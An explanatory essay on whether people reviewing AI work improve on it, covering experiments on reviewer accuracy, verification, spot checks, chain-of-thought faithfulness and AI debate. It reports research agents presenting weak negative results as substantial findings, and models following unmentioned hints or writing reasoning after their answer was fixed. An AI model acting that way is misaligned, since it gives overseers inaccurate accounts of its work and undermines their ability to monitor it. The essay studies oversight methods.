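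*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that allows this calculation. Its 192 participants received two-answer questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four questions, then spent about seven minutes on each one questioning an OpenAI model from 2023. Participants knew that the model was usually, but not always, right. It was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

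People got 55 percent right by themselves and 71 percent after questioning the model, but they would have got 75 percent by copying its answers. They ended up right in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, so *c* was 37.5 percent. The overall score implies that they ended up wrong in about 18 percent of the cases where it was right. The ratio of the first rate to the second is about 2.1, and with this model it had to be 3 to match the score from copying.

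In 40 of those 72 cases, the reviewers found contradictions in the model's answers or worked out the correct answer from its replies to their questions. In another 20, the model had given the correct answer during the conversation, so the reviewers had less to catch.

An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) was more encouraging, because people who questioned a model did better than both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants answered from their own knowledge when they had it and copied the model when they didn't. That strategy is sensible, but it becomes less useful as models come to know nearly everything the reviewer knows.

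Looking things up didn't solve the problem either. In a second study, Recchia's team let people research GPT-4's answers online, and the participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

### People and models compared with the better of the two

Questioning a chatbot about Lojban is only one task. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. They published a similar analysis in 2024, mostly about older kinds of AI. Both analyses report differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.5 is a medium-sized effect.

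| Comparison | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.53 means that the average person with AI outscores about 70 percent of people without it. So AI usually helps the person. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination usually did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

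*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 analysis, combining a human with an AI gained 0.46 over the better party alone when the human was better, and lost 0.54 when the AI was better. This fits the break-even condition, because when the model is stronger, a reviewer has few errors to correct and many right answers to spoil. An investigator checking an inquiry they couldn't have carried out is usually in this position.

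The 2026 figure for combined performance is less certain than the number of papers suggests. Only 54 experiments tested the AI alone, and the loss shrinks to 0.20 without the eight most unusual ones. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combinations, because in a small experiment the higher of two measured averages tends to be higher partly by luck, which exaggerates how good the better party was. Results also varied too much between experiments for the average to predict what will happen in any particular office.

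When people and AI handled different parts of a task, their combined performance came closer to that of the better one working alone, or exceeded it. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory because they tested many features of the experiments, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

A model can also make review easier by being less confident in its wrong answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes an experiment with several AI advisers, all right 66 percent of the time. They differed in the chance that they would state more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Each rise of 10 percentage points in that chance went with a gain of about 2 points in joint accuracy, relative to the better of the person and the AI. When an adviser's confidence is lower on its wrong answers, reviewers know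 which answers to check more closely, so they can raise *c* without raising *s*.

### Results that a program can check

Some results are hard to find but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

Mathematical proof is the extreme case. In 2026 AI models proved several famous conjectures and wrote some of the proofs in a form that Lean, a proof-checking program, could verify. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so nobody has to understand the argument to know it is valid. Mathematicians still need to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they meant, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. Such a checker catches almost every faulty step and almost never rejects a sound one, so by the break-even condition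 it is worth using however good the model is.

No program can fully check most investigations. For example, a program can confirm that a quoted sentence appears in a customs record and that the shipping totals add up, but it can't determine whether the totals answer the buyer's question or whether the analyst should have looked at warehouses instead.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with easily verified results and what it can do on open-ended ones. Part of their evidence is an experiment that all three helped to run, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus money for computing.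 The people who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers.

The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like those in the original papers. But they tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. The graders gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and complained, among other things, that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

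Other models reviewed the work and found many of the same faults while there was still time to fix them, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed their approach after that, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A pump buyer could get a similar report, which draws its conclusion even though the agent admits on page nine that it never looked at the factory's warehouse.

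Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same faults, but both models already have successors. The experiment is good evidence of a gap in summer 2026, but showing that the gap is growing would take measurements at several dates.

The method also depended on graders who had spent months on the same question, and no such graders exist for an inquiry that no human could have carried out. Ordinary expert review is a weak substitute. Kirgis and colleagues cite two tests by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees judged the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round.

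An investigator can sometimes check an open-ended conclusion by testing something it predicts. If a rival customer has bought the pumps and asked the factory to hold them, there should be crates in a warehouse. Suppose a visitor would see full crates 90 percent of the time if this explanation is true and 5 percent of the time if it isn't. Seeing them would then have a likelihood ratio of 18, which would raise a 50 percent probability to about 95 percent. The agent needed 40,000 documents to reach this explanation, but the visit takes a morning and doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning.

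### What spot checks find

Where no such test exists, the usual fallback is to check part of the work. Suppose the agent's report makes 200 claims, of which 5 are false, and the analyst has time to check 20 chosen at random. The chance that all 5 false claims lie among the 180 unchecked ones is

(180 × 179 × 178 × 177 × 176) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) ≈ 0.59

so the analyst has about a 41 percent chance of finding at least one. A 90 percent chance would require checking 74 claims. These figures assume that the analyst recognises a false claim on sight. If they recognise only half of those they check, the chance with 20 checks falls to about 23 percent.

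Random checks are good for estimating a report's error rate, but they give a minor detail, such as the spelling of a street name, the same weight as an important one, such as the date of the last shipment. An analyst with time for 20 checks might first verify the six or seven claims the conclusion depends on, then pick the rest at random. The analyst should draw this random sample rather than leave it to the model.

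AI agents did nearly all the work on Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis, including searching for studies, deciding which to include and extracting the numbers. To check this work, the researchers reviewed samples of 30 papers at each stage and had a model from a different company recheck 30 decisions per stage. Its decisions matched 90 percent of the agents' decisions on titles and abstracts and 83 percent of those on full papers. The disagreements on full papers arose because the model couldn't open the text. It found no errors in the averages, spreads or sample sizes extracted from 30 papers.

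If one paper in ten contained a wrong number, a random sample of 30 would include no such papers only about 4 percent of the time, so the true rate is probably below one in ten. But this assumes that the second model catches the errors in the sample, and the researchers warn that models from different companies may make similar mistakes.

Omitted studies are harder to detect. The agents rejected about 13,000 of 15,500 records after reading only the title and abstract. If they were wrong about 1 percent of these, they lost about 130 papers, while keeping 420. At that error rate, a random sample of 30 rejected records would include none of the lost papers about 74 percent of the time. No sample of rejected records could reveal a paper that the search never retrieved. The researchers acknowledge that their agents may have missed eligible studies and call for larger independent audits.

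The same limit applies to any report. If the agent never considered the rival customer, the analyst could check all 200 claims, find them all true and still have the wrong explanation. Checking the claims also would not expose a slanted selection of accurate evidence.

To test the agent's selection of evidence, the analyst has to read some of the documents it left out. Suppose the file holds 1,000 documents, the report cites 60, and 50 of the other 940 clearly count against its conclusion. Reading 30 of the uncited documents at random gives about an 81 percent chance of finding at least one of those 50. If several turn up, the analyst should ask why the report cites none of them. This check can only find neglected evidence that is in the file, so it would miss a private agreement that nobody documented.

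### Whether written reasoning shows how the model decided

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading it might be a way to check the whole inquiry at once if the reasoning is what researchers call faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually determined the answer.

A model's written reasoning often doesn't show how it reached its answer. Some experiments add a hint to the question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises studies from 2023 and 2025 in which models frequently followed such hints without mentioning them in their reasoning. It also cites 2026 work by Boppana and colleagues on "performative" reasoning, in which a model continues writing long after its answer is fixed. An analyst who reads three careful paragraphs on alternative explanations may therefore be reading text that the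 model produced after it had selected its answer.

Other results are more favourable. Studies from 2025, cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. A model adding up forty shipments, for example, probably does rely on the sums it writes down. In a test described in *Lie to Me* (2026), models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though the test covered only three such models and only hints about what the user believed. The same survey warns that a model can seem faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves an important factor out of its reasoning.

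An argument that can be checked on its own doesn't have to be faithful to how the model reached its conclusion. A proof is valid whether or not its author thought of it that way. If the agent argues that steady electricity use rules out a broken press, an engineer can judge that argument without knowing what went on inside the model. Faithfulness matters when a judgement weighs many things at once. If the model favoured the rival customer explanation because the analyst's request hinted at a rival, its stated reasons may all be decent, but it might have found equally decent ones for a bearing shortage.

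An investigator can test for this by changing the input. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models more consistent, describes the general method. The tester alters the factor the model called decisive and sees whether the answer changes as the stated reasoning implies. In the pump case, the analyst would replace the steady electricity bills with falling ones and run the agent again. If it still blames the rival customer for the same stated reason, electricity wasn't decisive. The analyst should also run the agent without any hint of the preferred answer. Models' answers vary from run to run, so each version needs several attempts, which is slow when an agent takes hours.

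Changing a factor to see whether the answer changes resembles the experiment in which Zhang and Li reversed the evidence in gene data to see whether agents would follow it. This check can show whether a factor affected the answer, but only if somebody thinks to change that factor.

### Two models arguing before a judge

An analyst who can't find the weak point in a report might get help from a model with an incentive to look for it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a method called debate, in which two equally capable models argue for opposing answers and a human or a weaker model decides which is right. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. If five of a report's 200 claims are false, an analyst who checks 20 at random has a 41 percent chance of finding at least one. An opposing model that has found one can point to it, so the analyst has only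 that claim to check.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate and related arrangements with 507 people. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. By design, about half the participants began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed. Participants picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

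Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, a statistically significant gain. In a comparison group, people questioned a single model that argued for one answer, and that answer was wrong half the time. Their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

The gain is real but easy to overstate. Guessing would score 50 percent, so people who read both sides, lost confidence in their first answer and then picked at random would also have moved from 41 towards 50 percent. The two groups' final scores differ by about 9 points, which could easily be chance because, judging by the percentages, each group had fewer than 100 people. When participants answered a related question instead of the one debated, they scored 58.4 percent, which was not significantly better than guessing.

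People who were at least 75 percent confident after the debate were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for everyone in the same analysis. Combining several people's separate votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy, which is one more reason to collect judgements separately.

Debate helped model judges less than human judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that fall could be chance. Replacing the human judge with a cheaper model therefore looks risky, even though these models were far more accurate than the people. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that after debates on disputed factual claims, human judges were right 70.1 percent of the time, and models playing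 human-like characters were right up to 78.5 percent of the time. These final scores alone don't show how much the debate contributed.

Earlier results were also mixed. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text they couldn't read in full. In 2023 Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. Carro and colleagues summarise later work as showing that debate is less dependable when the debaters lack that advantage. In an investigation they often have it, because the agents have read 40,000 documents that the analyst hasn't.

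Recchia and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing an investigator's ordinary situation, and its results are less encouraging. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. They were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the others, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in how much they improved. The arguments helped when the model was wrong, but they also made people less willing to follow it in general, and the probabilities these people gave were less accurate overall.

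Like a spot check, debate can miss an answer that nobody proposed, because the judge chooses only among the answers being debated. If the models argue over bearings and a broken press, but the rival customer has the pumps, whichever model wins will be wrong.

### Whether to delegate to the better reasoner

If the model reasons better than the investigator and review tends to lower its accuracy, the investigator may have little reason to keep reviewing. Martin's description of intelligence work as delegation, published in September 2026, can support handing over the whole job. A minister who reads an intelligence estimate hasn't repeated the analysis and judges it mostly by the service's reputation and methods. On this view, an investigator who insists on following every step of a better reasoner's work is like a minister who insists on interpreting the satellite pictures.

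The experiments partly support this argument. Participants in Recchia's study would have done better by copying the model, and so would many of the teams in the 2024 analysis. Requiring people to understand a conclusion before accepting it would also rule out true explanations that are too complicated to follow. And people can feel they understand a report without being any better at telling whether it is right, like the raters who preferred more elaborate scientific theories even though these predicted no better.

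Human understanding is still worth keeping because the evidence that a model is better, such as a score of 90 percent, comes from past cases with known outcomes, and the next case may be different. A model could have an excellent record on ordinary factory stoppages and a poor one when somebody is hiding the cause. Similarly, nobody could have used Canadian analysts' good record on routine forecasts to predict how well an intelligence service would judge Iraq's weapons.

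Understanding also helps people notice when things start to go wrong. Edmondson argues that the pressures of fast digital systems rarely cause immediate errors. If so, people running a service who count only the errors they notice could conclude that delegation is going well.

Delegating to a model also differs from delegating to an agency. A minister can ask several agencies, and they may disagree, as the State Department's experts and the CIA did in 2002 about Iraq's nuclear programme. If every agency uses the same model, that disagreement may disappear. Someone must also answer for the result. The fact that a model is usually right would be weak grounds for a warrant, because a detective has to give the court grounds that a judge can examine and a defendant can later contest.

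Much of this disagreement depends on whether there is a record of similar cases. People rely on weather forecasts without understanding the equations, because anyone can compare thousands of forecasts with the weather. An investigator could rely on a model in the same way for shipment dates, where people find errors quickly. But there may be only a handful of comparable cases for a question such as whether a foreign government is hiding weapons. Then nobody knows *p* or whether review passes the break-even test. Because a wrong answer could do serious harm, there is then good reason to keep people who can challenge the model's answer, even if they sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one.

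The CIA's deputy director expects its officers to eventually manage teams of AI agents. If they do, no officer could follow every agent's reasoning, so the agency will have to decide how much its officers need to understand.

An organisation can keep some understanding without giving up the model's accuracy. Its analysts could work, say, one case in ten from start to finish without seeing the model's answer, while the model works on the same case separately. If the analysts are right 60 percent of the time and the model 90 percent, using the analysts' answers in those cases would lower overall accuracy from 90 to 87 percent. Reporting the model's answers and keeping the analysts' for comparison would avoid that loss, though it would still take the analysts' time. The analysts would stay in practice, and once the outcomes were known, the organisation could estimate whether they or the model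 currently reasoned better.
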